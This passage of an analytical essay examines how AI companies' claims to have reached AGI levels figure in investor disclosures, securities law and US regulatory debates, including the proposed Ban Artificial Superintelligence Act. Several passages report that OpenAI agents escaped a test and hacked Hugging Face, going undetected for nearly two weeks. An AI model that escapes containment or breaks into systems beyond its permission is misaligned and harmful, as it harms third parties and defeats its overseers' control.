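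The same day, OpenAI published the essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on companies to slow down. The Next Web presented this as a sign that Nvidia and OpenAI judged the model differently. They may have, but the two statements do not conflict, because someone who believed that AGI had arrived might also want more caution. Brockman told Stratechery that safety and alignment were becoming almost the bottleneck to development.

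### Altman's date for AGI

新智元 reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the end of 2026 as his date for AGI in an interview released on the day of Nvidia's earnings call. The outlet connected the deadline with OpenAI's plans to list its shares. Brockman, OpenAI's president, announced that "we're there" about four months before that date. The two may have been using different definitions, or Altman may have been thinking of a model that OpenAI had yet to finish.

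Altman made a smaller claim after the launch. On September 29, less than four weeks after the announcement of an "AGI era", he told developers at OpenAI's DevDay, "We now have an AI research intern," as reported in *We now have an AI research intern* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had described the intern's job in advance. Altman has also forecast AGI by the end of 2026. If he announces then that OpenAI has achieved it, the first question will be which of the company's definitions he is using.

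## Level claims made to investors

In July 2024 OpenAI planned to show its five levels to investors and, as Quartz noted, might revise them after hearing the response. Existing shareholders could therefore influence the scale, even though they would benefit from one on which OpenAI seemed to advance quickly.

OpenAI announced its next funding round that autumn, the day after Altman said at DevDay that the company had "clearly" reached level 2. It raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Investors negotiate for weeks before such an announcement, so the remark is very unlikely to have persuaded them. They may have heard the same claim earlier in private, but it is not publicly known whether OpenAI used the levels to sell the round. The $100 billion profit test from OpenAI's deal with Microsoft would be easier for an investor to use in a forecast than the label "Reasoner".

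### SoftBank's slides and Son's forecasts

SoftBank, the Japanese investment group led by Masayoshi Son, became one of OpenAI's largest backers. In 2025 it committed up to $40 billion to the company, according to Kaohoon International's *SoftBank Vows to Lead ‘Artificial Super Intelligence’ Revolution With Aggressive Bets*.

On February 3, 2025, SoftBank and OpenAI announced a joint venture to sell AI agents to Japanese companies. The slides that SoftBank Group (2025) published that day include the headings "AGI's First Target: Enterprises" and "Billions of Agents". "Agents" is the name of OpenAI's third level, but the slides give no level numbers and do not claim that any model has reached AGI. SoftBank also planned to spend $3 billion a year on the product for its own companies, which made it OpenAI's investor, partner and customer. Its annual report (SoftBank Group, 2025) describes the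 venture's product more plainly as "cutting-edge AI agents".

Son's predicted date for AGI moved much closer in 16 months, according to The Star's *SoftBank CEO Son says artificial general intelligence will come within 10 years* (2023), Verdict, and Axios' *OpenAI and SoftBank partner to push AGI and agents* (2025).

| Date of forecast | When AGI would arrive | Latest date implied |
|---|---|---|
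| October 2023 | within 10 years | October 2033 |
| June 2024 | in three to five years | June 2029 |
| February 2025 | much sooner than two years | February 2027 |

Models improved a lot over this period, which is a good reason to bring a forecast forward, but Son may also have changed what he meant by AGI. In June 2024 he expected AGI to be about ten times smarter than people. The heise online article *Softbank CEO cooperates with OpenAI and believes in AGI soon* suggested that his later optimism might rest on a new understanding of AGI, borrowed from Altman. If so, his forecast moved forward partly because the new definition was easier to meet.

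Nobody can check the ten-times standard because it has no unit. If people score 60% on a test, no machine can score ten times as much. Son's description of superintelligence as 10,000 times better than human intelligence has the same problem. By 2026 he was telling shareholders about superintelligence instead. In *CEO Message*, Son (2026) described AI moving from conversation to agents and then to superintelligence, for which SoftBank wanted to be the leading platform.

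### Zhipu and MiniMax in Hong Kong

Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 through a route for specialist technology companies that do not meet the exchange's usual financial requirements. MiniMax reported revenue of $53.4 million for the first nine months of 2025 and raised $614 million in the offering, according to WIXX. Its investors were mostly paying for future progress, so statements about how far AI had come could matter a lot to them.

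Zhipu already had a scale of its own. In December 2024 its chief operating officer described five levels of AGI, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2024) reported:

1. language
2. solving complex problems
3. using tools, including operating phones and computers as a person does
4. learning by itself
5. surpassing people, for example by investigating the laws of nature

Zhipu's first three levels resemble OpenAI's, but level 4 means self-learning at Zhipu and invention at OpenAI. Zhipu considered its work on the first level very good and saw the second emerging in models like o1.

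Zhipu sorted its models for prospective investors by three human faculties (deep thinking, cognition and tool use), not by AGI level. It presented AGI as a goal, and Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised on the offering, called AGI the company's "ultimate goal". Zhipu raised about HK$4.35 billion, or roughly $560 million. Its founder still described AGI as the next step in July 2026, according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*.

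Zhipu also gave investors a ranking they could check, in which its model GLM-4.5 had placed third in the world across twelve benchmarks in July 2025. Its combined score was 63.2, while competing models scored between 46.3 and 65.0. Zhipu's paid industry consultant supplied the ranking, but anyone with access to the models could rerun the tests. Investors could also see a less flattering result in the breakdown, where GLM-4.5 scored 68.8 on the seven reasoning tests, about halfway between the weakest competitor and the strongest.

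MiniMax told prospective investors that "current models" had reached "the threshold of Level 3", or Agents, on OpenAI's scale. The claim appeared in a chapter of background information and covered the whole industry, without ranking MiniMax's own models. MiniMax attributed the judgement to OpenAI's roadmap, but the roadmap only lists the levels, not which one models have reached. "Threshold" could mean that models had just entered Level 3 or were about to.

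MiniMax's later statements make the scale harder to follow:

| Date | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| before the January 2026 listing | MiniMax | models worldwide are at "the threshold of Level 3" |
| March 2026 | Yan Junjie, chief executive | "L4 to L5 levels of intelligence" should emerge in coding over the coming year |
| talk published in July 2026 | Mars Xue, vice president | coding is "getting very close to L3" |

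Read in order, these claims suggest that the industry reached the threshold of level 3, that months later coding models were still below it, and that they might be at level 5 by early 2027. Different criteria probably explain much of this inconsistency. The listing used OpenAI's short definition, AI that can take actions. Xue (2026) required a model to plan a task and deliver the final result "just like a human", which is much harder. Yan's forecast, in MiniMax's annual results, described AI becoming a colleague rather than a tool. But a level 5 system on OpenAI's scale does the work of a whole organization, which is far more than a good colleague does.

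Xue also said that MiniMax defines AGI as an agent that can pass "generalized Turing Tests", in which it handles language, images, video and sound as people do. The definition suits MiniMax, which sells models for language, video and audio. A company with only a language model could not meet it.

### Integral AI's "AGI-capable" model

In December 2025 Integral AI, a small Tokyo company founded in 2021 by two former Google employees, announced in a press release that it had successfully tested the "world's first AGI-capable model". The release did not offer shares or mention a funding round, but the claim also reached people interested in startups through F4 Fund's profile of the company. The profile describes Integral AI as "focused on developing" such a model, which makes the model sound less finished than the release does, though the profile may be older.

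Integral AI chose three criteria for AGI:

| Criterion | What the company required | What an outside tester would need |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous skill learning | the system teaches itself new skills in unfamiliar areas, without existing datasets or human help | the training records, and tasks the company had not seen |
| Safe and reliable mastery | learning causes no catastrophic risks or unintended side effects | many trials and an agreed list of harms |
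| Energy efficiency | learning a skill takes no more energy than a person would need | electricity readings, and a rule for what to count |

Integral AI's criteria are more specific than most definitions of AGI, and the energy criterion allows a calculation. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so 100 hours of practice takes about 2 kilowatt-hours. A large AI chip drawing 700 watts would use that much in less than three hours. If the comparison covers the person's whole body, at roughly 100 watts, the chip could run for about 14 hours. The result also depends on whether the tester counts the energy used to train the model before it started learning the new skill. Integral AI didn't address these choices or publish an energy figure.

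The company offered little evidence for its claim. It reported that robots had acquired new skills in real environments without human supervision, but it gave no scores and named no outside tester. Its public demonstrations were short clips of simple robotics, puzzles and software navigation. The company also mentioned an interactive sandbox in the release. Trying a model in a sandbox can reveal failures, but not what data the model learned from or how much electricity it used.

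The term "AGI-capable" could mean that the model is AGI or that it might become AGI. Chief executive Jad Tarifi called the model "still in its infancy". Even if the model met all three of the company's own criteria, that would not establish that it matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. For example, a robot could learn a dozen household skills safely and efficiently but still be unable to read a contract.

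### The "AGI era" and OpenAI's listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a public listing on June 8, 2026, a week after Anthropic did, according to PitchBook (2026). On September 3, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". The company was by then valued at $852 billion, more than five times its October 2024 valuation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic with a model*, which cited the Financial Times. The article called Brockman's words a declaration by "an interested party at a moment when the declaration is worth money".

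That is a fair description of the incentive, but the timing does not prove motive. OpenAI also had a competitive reason to promote Astra, a new model with strong results, because it was trying to retake the technical lead from Anthropic. And OpenAI has raised money so often that almost any announcement would fall near a funding event by chance. Internal messages linking the remark to the listing would be much better evidence, but none are public.

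The effect of a level claim on a valuation is also uncertain. PitchBook's analysis of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation depends on gross margins of 40% to 50% and yearly revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion by 2030. PitchBook estimated that the company's fair value would drop by 70% to 81% if the margin fell below 35%. An AGI claim could raise the valuation only if it led investors to expect more revenue or better margins.

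### What securities law treats as a promise

Under US law, a company selling shares must not misstate a material fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Courts usually dismiss complaints about vague boasting, known as puffery, because they think no reasonable investor would rely on it. The law treats opinions and forecasts less strictly than statements of fact but more strictly than puffery. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis.

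Some of the claims above were made in Japan or Hong Kong, which have their own rules, but they illustrate the categories well:

| Kind of statement | Example | What could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact | Zhipu's third place on twelve benchmarks | the tests gave a different result |
| Opinion | Brockman's "I do think we're there" | he did not believe it, or withheld facts that undermined it |
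| Forecast | Son's AGI in much less than two years | he did not expect it, or withheld facts that undermined it |
| Vague praise | "Welcome to the AGI era" | almost nothing |

Calling a model revolutionary is puffery, whereas saying that it completes three-day tasks unaided is a statement of fact. A claim to have reached "Level 3", which OpenAI's scale calls "Agents", could be either. With a published test and pass mark, the claim would be as checkable as a benchmark score. OpenAI's scale has neither, which confuses listeners and also means that a company accused of exaggerating could argue that its own reading of "Agents" was reasonable.

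Regulators have acted against exaggerated AI claims when they could identify a specific false statement. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000 without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC found that Delphia had advertised AI that used its clients' data when it had no such system, and that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $42 million. They alleged that he told investors AI completed the purchases when people were doing almost all of the work.

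None of these cases concerned AGI, but they show which parts of an AGI announcement carry the most legal risk. Calling a model "AGI-capable" would be hard to disprove in court. A statement that robots learned without human supervision would be much easier to test, because it depends on whether anyone helped them. Nate was a private startup, so unlisted companies can face such charges too.

### Anthropic's filing

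The rules are strictest when a company prepares to sell shares to the public. In June 2026 Anthropic announced its draft filing in a notice under Rule 135, which allows a company to give only basic facts about a planned offering. Once the SEC has approved a registration statement for use, investors who buy the shares can sue the company over a material misstatement in it without proving that the company meant to deceive. US law protects many forecasts by listed companies that come with meaningful warnings, but that protection does not cover initial public offerings.

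On November 10, 2026, Anthropic reported in an amended filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research in its safety policy. It based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because the threshold applies if acceleration is observed or expected.

Anthropic's announcement resembles a level claim because the company said it had passed a threshold it had defined itself, though it did not claim to have reached AGI. Without the explanation in the filing, someone who heard that Anthropic had "met the threshold" would probably assume, wrongly, that its current models had already sped up research by the required amount.

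Anthropic's interests were mixed, because investors may welcome faster research that could lead to better products but may also worry about the risks that led Anthropic to set the threshold. Investors still had to rely largely on the company's own judgement because it had redacted so much of METR's evidence.

If research does not accelerate as Anthropic expected in the filing, investors can ask what the company knew in November 2026 and whether its expectation was reasonable. OpenAI's investors cannot ask a comparable question about Brockman's "AGI era".

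## Level claims in debates over regulation

Claims about AGI can influence the laws AI companies have to follow. In 2025, OpenAI told the US government that AGI was near and asked for more infrastructure and light regulation. A few months later, White House advisers who also wanted light regulation argued that AGI was not near. In September 2026, two members of Congress proposed a ban on AI at or above human level on the same day that OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the "AGI era".

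### OpenAI's case for infrastructure and light rules

On March 13, 2025, Lehane (2025), then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, sent the White House proposals for its AI Action Plan. Lehane wrote that the American AI sector "approaches artificial general intelligence", while China's Communist Party was determined to overtake it by 2030. He asked for:

- voluntary cooperation with the federal government, in return for relief from the 781 AI bills then proposed in US states
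- tax credits, loans and faster permits for data centres and power lines
- freedom to train models on copyrighted material
- more use of AI by federal agencies

Lehane did not define AGI or say when it would arrive. A company can say that it is "approaching" AGI at any stage of its work, so this was a very weak level claim. His best evidence was that computers used to take about 20 years to beat people at a new benchmark and now took one or two. This suggests fast progress on tests but does not show how many abilities were still missing.

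Altman was more specific two months later. In *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), prepared for a Senate hearing on May 8, he called AGI "a weakly defined term" but described it as a system that can "tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". He was confident that OpenAI would reach it by the end of Trump's term in January 2029. Brockman had told the Senate in 2016 that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away, so Altman's date was close to the early end of that range. Altman's definition was easier to meet than the one in OpenAI's charter because it required only human-level performance and did not mention autonomy.

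Altman's policy request followed from the forecast. "Infrastructure is destiny, and we need a lot more of it," he wrote, before describing Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data centre project. The chairman, Senator Ted Cruz, was receptive, and opened the hearing by calling for the "light touch" that Congress had applied to the internet in the 1990s, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025). When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the federal standards agency, NIST, needed to support AI standards, Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." The other three witnesses said yes, according to the committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025).

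In 2023, Altman proposed a federal agency to license and audit AI models (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's models were then chatbots that it would later place at level 1. By 2025 he wanted much less regulation, a shift noted in *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (Lima-Strong, 2025). If the need for rules grew with nearness to AGI, he should have asked for stricter ones. Other things had changed, including the administration and the strength of Chinese competitors, and nearness to AGI evidently did not determine what OpenAI asked for.

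OpenAI also asked for infrastructure without relying on a claim that its models had reached a given AGI level. In a second letter to the White House, dated October 27, 2025, Lehane (2025) asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year. He argued mainly from electricity figures, noting that China had added 429 gigawatts in 2024 and the United States 51. The covering letter mentions AGI only in a sentence about OpenAI's mission.

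### GPT-5 as evidence against AGI

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and many people found it less impressive than they had expected. Two days later David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). In the full post, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he rejected the prediction that one model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a "godlike superintelligence". He pointed out that five American companies had models of similar ability and kept overtaking one another. He also called apocalyptic predictions of job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself".

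Sacks's post does not name GPT-5 or any proposed law. The economist Tyler Cowen, who reposted it with approval, connected it to GPT-5. Sacks touched on regulation when he warned that governments might turn companies' safety work into a tool of censorship. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further and wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong".

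The evidence did not support Krishnan's conclusion. Similar scores were a good argument against one model pulling far ahead of the rest, but they gave no reason to doubt that several companies could reach AGI in the same year. Sacks himself acknowledged that the situation could change.

The launch was also a poor measure of progress because OpenAI chose which model to call GPT-5. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* argued that the company should have saved the name for a larger advance, and predicted that policymakers would accept the claim that AI progress was slowing. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5's time horizon was more than twice that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released six months earlier. Fewer people would probably have concluded that progress was slowing if OpenAI had given the same model a more modest name.

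Models improved greatly over the following year, but Sacks still opposed strict rules. In August 2026 he said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Sacks's distrust of government control would be a reason to oppose a licensing office whether or not AGI was near, so the GPT-5 launch may have given him an argument without changing his mind.

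### Altman's warnings in the week of Astra

By the summer of 2026, Altman was making larger claims than the one Sacks had dismissed. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on a podcast released in late July (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). The singularity is the point at which AI overtakes people and technological change becomes unpredictable. That month, OpenAI agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech, did not accept the incident as proof of a singularity, because the agents were pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI could still shut them down.

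On September 2, the day before the Astra launch, Altman told Axios that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". He described models as "superhuman in many of their capabilities" and said that progress on safety would now set OpenAI's pace. He did not want to sound "too doomer", and he called OpenAI "the pragmatic centrists". His warning did not depend on any definition of AGI, because a model that is superhuman at hacking is dangerous even if it cannot do most other things people do.

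Altman gave the interview at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, where officials had just endorsed principles that advise against creating new regulators specifically for AI, according to Forkast. The principles recommend using each industry's existing rules instead. Brockman made his AGI remark a day later, so it could not have affected them.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled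 Congress.

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the sponsors announced the bill on the same day as Astra's launch and Brockman's AGI remark. Their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), mentions neither Astra nor AGI. The sponsors based their case on the July escape, which involved more than 1,000 agents and took OpenAI nearly two weeks to discover, and on promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if they could not keep it safe. They may not have had time to cite Astra that day, but when they introduced the bill almost three weeks later, their summary did not mention it either.

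Sanders had also quoted AI executives in support of an earlier bill for a moratorium on data centres. The bill's findings, listed in *Section by Section* (2026), include Amodei's prediction that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power". Sanders's office added in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* that Musk, Hassabis and Amodei had all expressed some support for slowing down.

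For a lawmaker who wants a ban, a company's admission that its agents broke into another company's computers is better evidence than a claim to have reached AGI. Critics can dismiss the AGI claim as marketing because it brings the company publicity, while the company gains much less from admitting a break-in. Axios noted that some people also regard warnings of doom as hype, but that objection is weaker against an incident with a known victim than against a prediction.

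#### Where the ban would begin

The bill's sponsors have set very different thresholds for superintelligence. On X, Sanders called it "an artificial mind smarter than any human". Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also includes systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most people would call such a system AGI.

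Under the summary's wording, Brockman's "I do think we're there" would be close to an admission that OpenAI possessed a banned system. OpenAI would have a strong reason to argue that Astra was not AGI, as it did with GPT-4 when Musk sued. The summary does not specify which people a system must match or how many tasks make a "broad range". Those gaps would matter more in a criminal case than at a press briefing, because US courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague to give fair notice of what they forbid.

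The bill would also ban systems that fall short of superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns circumventing restrictions to hack into computers.

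Reason objected that these traits describe AI already in use. The sponsors had said so themselves, in a September release stating that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". How far the objection succeeds depends on how a court would read the first trait:

| Reading of the trait | Evidence from 2026 | Would it cover existing models? |
|---|---|---|
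| Automates some research tasks | OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October | yes |
| Greatly accelerates research | METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI | probably |
| Automates the whole research process | people still directed the work at both companies | no |

OpenAI's claim to have an automated research intern would be riskier for the company under this bill than Brockman's remark about AGI, because it matches the first trait almost exactly and OpenAI published figures to support it.

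The sponsors could reply that they mean to stop current development, since the bill would also pause advanced AI. That answers the complaint that the bill is too broad, but not the complaint that its title implies a narrower ban. A voter who supports banning machines "smarter than any human" may not want to outlaw a coding assistant that speeds up research.

Casar has since proposed a narrower measure. On November 6, the day after METR published its estimate, he posted "Ban RSI", referring to recursive self-improvement. He later said a "skinny bill" on the subject was a priority for the next Congress. Reason noted that the existing bill uses the term only once and never defines it.

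### How one claim can support opposite policies

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the ban. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the campaigner Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot". Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank ITIF (2026), called a ban "a profound mistake", arguing that more capable AI could bring medical breakthroughs and lower costs.

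These people could all agree about how capable AI will soon be. What divides them is a further assumption:

| Who | View of AI's progress | Further assumption | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in 2025 | AGI is near | China will lead if America slows down | more infrastructure, fewer rules |
| ITIF | much more capable AI is possible | its benefits are too valuable to give up | no ban |
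| Sanders and Casar | companies are building systems too powerful to control | safety rules must come before further progress | a pause and a ban |
| Sacks in 2025 | a single runaway AGI is not in sight | competition prevents dangerous concentrations of power | vigorous competition |

If AGI is near, decisions about AI are more urgent, but that does not determine what those decisions should be. A senator who learns that AGI will arrive in two years has a reason to build power stations quickly if she fears that China will get there first, and a reason to halt AI development if she fears that nobody can control AGI. Someone with both fears might want an international agreement, which the Sanders bill would also pursue.

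A company that makes a level claim to win support for faster development cannot control how others use that claim. OpenAI's March 2025 claim that AGI was approaching would have been equally useful in the findings of a bill to stop AGI development.

### What triggers the law

The main AI laws in force in Europe and California base their requirements largely on the amount of computation a developer uses for training, measured in arithmetic operations. A declaration of AGI, or of a level on any company's scale, does not trigger them.

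| Law or proposal | Status | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, strictest rules for general-purpose models | in force | more than 10^25 training operations, or a decision by the European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | in force | more than 10^26 training operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Trump's 2026 executive order | voluntary | new frontier models, for federal review |
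| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | proposed | human-level ability across a broad range of tasks, or one precursor trait |

ArcaMax reported that Trump's order set up the reviews shortly before members of both parties released a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years. "Frontier" refers to the most advanced models of the time, whether or not anyone considers them AGI.

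A developer can easily record whether it has passed a computing threshold, and the result is hard to dispute. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, a cluster of 100,000 chips, about the size of the one that trained Astra, would pass the European threshold in 28 hours and the Californian one in 12 days. The developer would know that the rules applied long before it had a finished model to make public claims about.

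The disadvantage of using computing power is that it measures effort rather than ability. A different harness raised Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score without further training, so a law based only on the number of training operations would treat the model the same with either harness. The EU addresses this by letting the Commission consider other evidence, including benchmark results and the number of users. A developer whose model is above the threshold can also argue that the model does not pose the risks the strictest rules are meant for. This gives the developer an incentive to play down abilities that it would benefit from promoting at a product launch.

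California's revenue test is instead meant to place the heaviest duties on companies that can afford them, so a small company with an extraordinarily capable model could escape those duties.

European lawmakers agreed on their threshold in December 2023, a month after Google DeepMind's researchers posted their scale and before OpenAI's five levels became public. Their choice therefore does not show that they examined level claims and rejected them. California's lawmakers had both scales available when they acted in 2025. Even a legislator who fully trusted OpenAI would have good reason not to use its announcements as a trigger for regulation, because a company could avoid the resulting inspections and fines by not declaring AGI.

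Some lawmakers want the government to test AI models' abilities directly. In September 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate, which would create an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the programme would look for systems that work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition in most domains, and might modify themselves to escape control. Those criteria resemble a definition of AGI, but federal evaluators, not developers, would decide whether a model meets them.

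## Whether the criteria loosened and the claims still informed

Since 2023, AI developers and one of their main suppliers have told customers, reporters, investors and lawmakers that AI models have reached a given AGI level. The table compares ten of these claims.

| Claim | Criterion | Evidence offered | Judge | Cost of a false claim | Qualification, then or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 chatbots are Emerging AGI (Google DeepMind researchers, November 2023) | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person at most cognitive tasks | published descriptions and experience of using the chatbots | the researchers | embarrassment | the placements are approximate |
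| o1 has reached level 2, Reasoners (Altman, October 2024) | basic problem-solving as good as that of a person with a doctorate and no tools | a science exam on which o1 beat experts | Altman | little | o1 is very smart at closed, well-defined tasks |
| 2025 brought agents that do real cognitive work (Altman, June 2025) | none stated; level 3 requires several days of actions | products such as Operator and deep research | Altman | disappointed subscribers | none known |
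| "AGI-capable model" (Integral AI, December 2025) | learns skills by itself, safely, on no more energy than a person | short demonstrations without scores | the company | little, unless investors relied on it | the model is "still in its infancy" |
| Models are at "the threshold of Level 3" (MiniMax, before its January 2026 listing) | AI that can take actions | OpenAI's list of levels | MiniMax | possible claims by investors | coding is "getting very close to L3" |
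| "We basically have built AGI" (Altman, February 2026) | unclear | none | Altman | a possible dispute with Microsoft | he meant it spiritually |
| "We've achieved AGI" (Huang, March 2026) | AI that can build a company worth over $1 billion | a hypothetical app | Huang | little | agents have no chance of building Nvidia |
| OpenAI has a research intern (OpenAI, September 2026) | well-defined research tasks under human direction, some lasting a few days | usage figures, later success rates | OpenAI | loss of trust | agents still need a lot of steering |
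| "I do think we're there" (Brockman, September 2026) | unclear | Astra's test scores | Brockman | loss of trust, perhaps lawsuits by investors | AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing" |
| "AGI has arrived" (Huang, September 2026) | none | the model's name and the number of chips | Huang | little | none known |

In every row, the speaker or the speaker's company decided whether the model had met the criterion. Outsiders sometimes supplied measurements, as ARC Prize did for Astra, but ARC Prize declined to call its own result AGI. A false declaration would have harmed OpenAI most while its contract with Microsoft contained the AGI clause.

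### Levels granted below their criterion

Huang's March claim is the clearest case of level inflation. The test he accepted required an AI to build a company worth more than a billion dollars. He described how an agent might do this, but no agent had, and he did not cite any real business. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that an AI put in charge of a small shop in San Francisco fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months, though one badly run shop does not show what the best agents can do.

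Altman inflated o1's level only if "basic" problem-solving means everyday problems and not science exams.

For agents, the inflation came mostly from OpenAI using the same name for level 3 and for its products. It sold products called agents about a year and a half before models could do software work that would take a human several days, and even then the models succeeded only half the time. OpenAI did not announce that Operator had reached level 3, but a customer who knew the five levels could easily have thought it had.

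Brockman's September claim and Huang's second one are harder to test, because AGI Society found no criterion in either statement that a model could fall short of. Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* pointed out that several Claude models scored higher. Without a criterion, nobody can tell whether that result counts against Brockman's claim. A vague claim is therefore harder to accuse of inflation than a precise one, although it deserves less trust.

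### Criteria that changed

OpenAI's research intern goal provides the best evidence that a company loosened a criterion, because OpenAI described the goal both before and after claiming success. The September 2026 description dropped the earlier requirement that the intern work autonomously, the condition OpenAI's agents were least able to meet.

OpenAI's descriptions of AGI have also become easier to meet. Altman's definition in his 2025 Senate testimony required only human-level ability, but OpenAI has not withdrawn the stricter definition in its 2018 charter. The company therefore has several definitions, and its executives rarely specify which they mean.

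Microsoft also had two standards. In March 2023, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, argued that people could reasonably view GPT-4 as an early and incomplete version of AGI. That same year, Microsoft reportedly agreed with OpenAI on a contract that tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. Kahn concluded that Microsoft ignored the financial definition when this suited its marketing. The two positions did not directly contradict each other, because an incomplete AGI need not trigger a contract about a finished one.

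Other criteria became stricter. The profit threshold in Microsoft's contract may have risen by 20% a year. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework requires results on ten separate faculties, while the 2023 scale required them only on most tasks. Huang's 2023 definition, passing tests of normal human intelligence, was easier to meet than the later test of running a billion-dollar company, but that test was no longer harder once he let a short-lived app count as the company.

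Whether developers loosen or tighten their criteria seems to depend on whether they are announcing an achievement. OpenAI and Huang loosened theirs while claiming success, and Google DeepMind's researchers tightened theirs in a paper that rated no models. These cases are too few to establish a rule, but they are a reason to look for a definition written before the announcement.

Even a definition published in advance can mislead. Forrester, the research firm that declared AGI after Astra's launch, had already defined four stages of AGI. The first, "competent AGI", requires a system to act effectively in a specific domain under close supervision. Google DeepMind's scale sets a much higher standard for "competent AGI". Forrester did not change its criterion after the fact, but a reader who knows only DeepMind's scale would think Forrester was claiming much more than it was.

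### The case that critics moved the bar

Claims would have grown even if every speaker had been scrupulous, because the models improved so much. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best of the leading models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Six months later, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The index compares models with one another and has no score that marks AGI, but the rise shows that progress extended beyond one set of puzzles.

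Models also passed some of the tests that people had once associated with machine intelligence, but this did not settle whether they had reached AGI. In March 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego reported that judges in a Turing test identified GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, much more often than they identified the actual humans as human.

Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AI researchers used to redefine the boundary between person and machine after each advance, from chess to Go to chatbots, to keep the two apart. He adds that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions. Agüera y Arcas told him that many people who now use the term "AGI" really mean superintelligence. Agüera y Arcas thinks they confuse how capable a system is with how general it is, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large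 language models were general but barely articulate.

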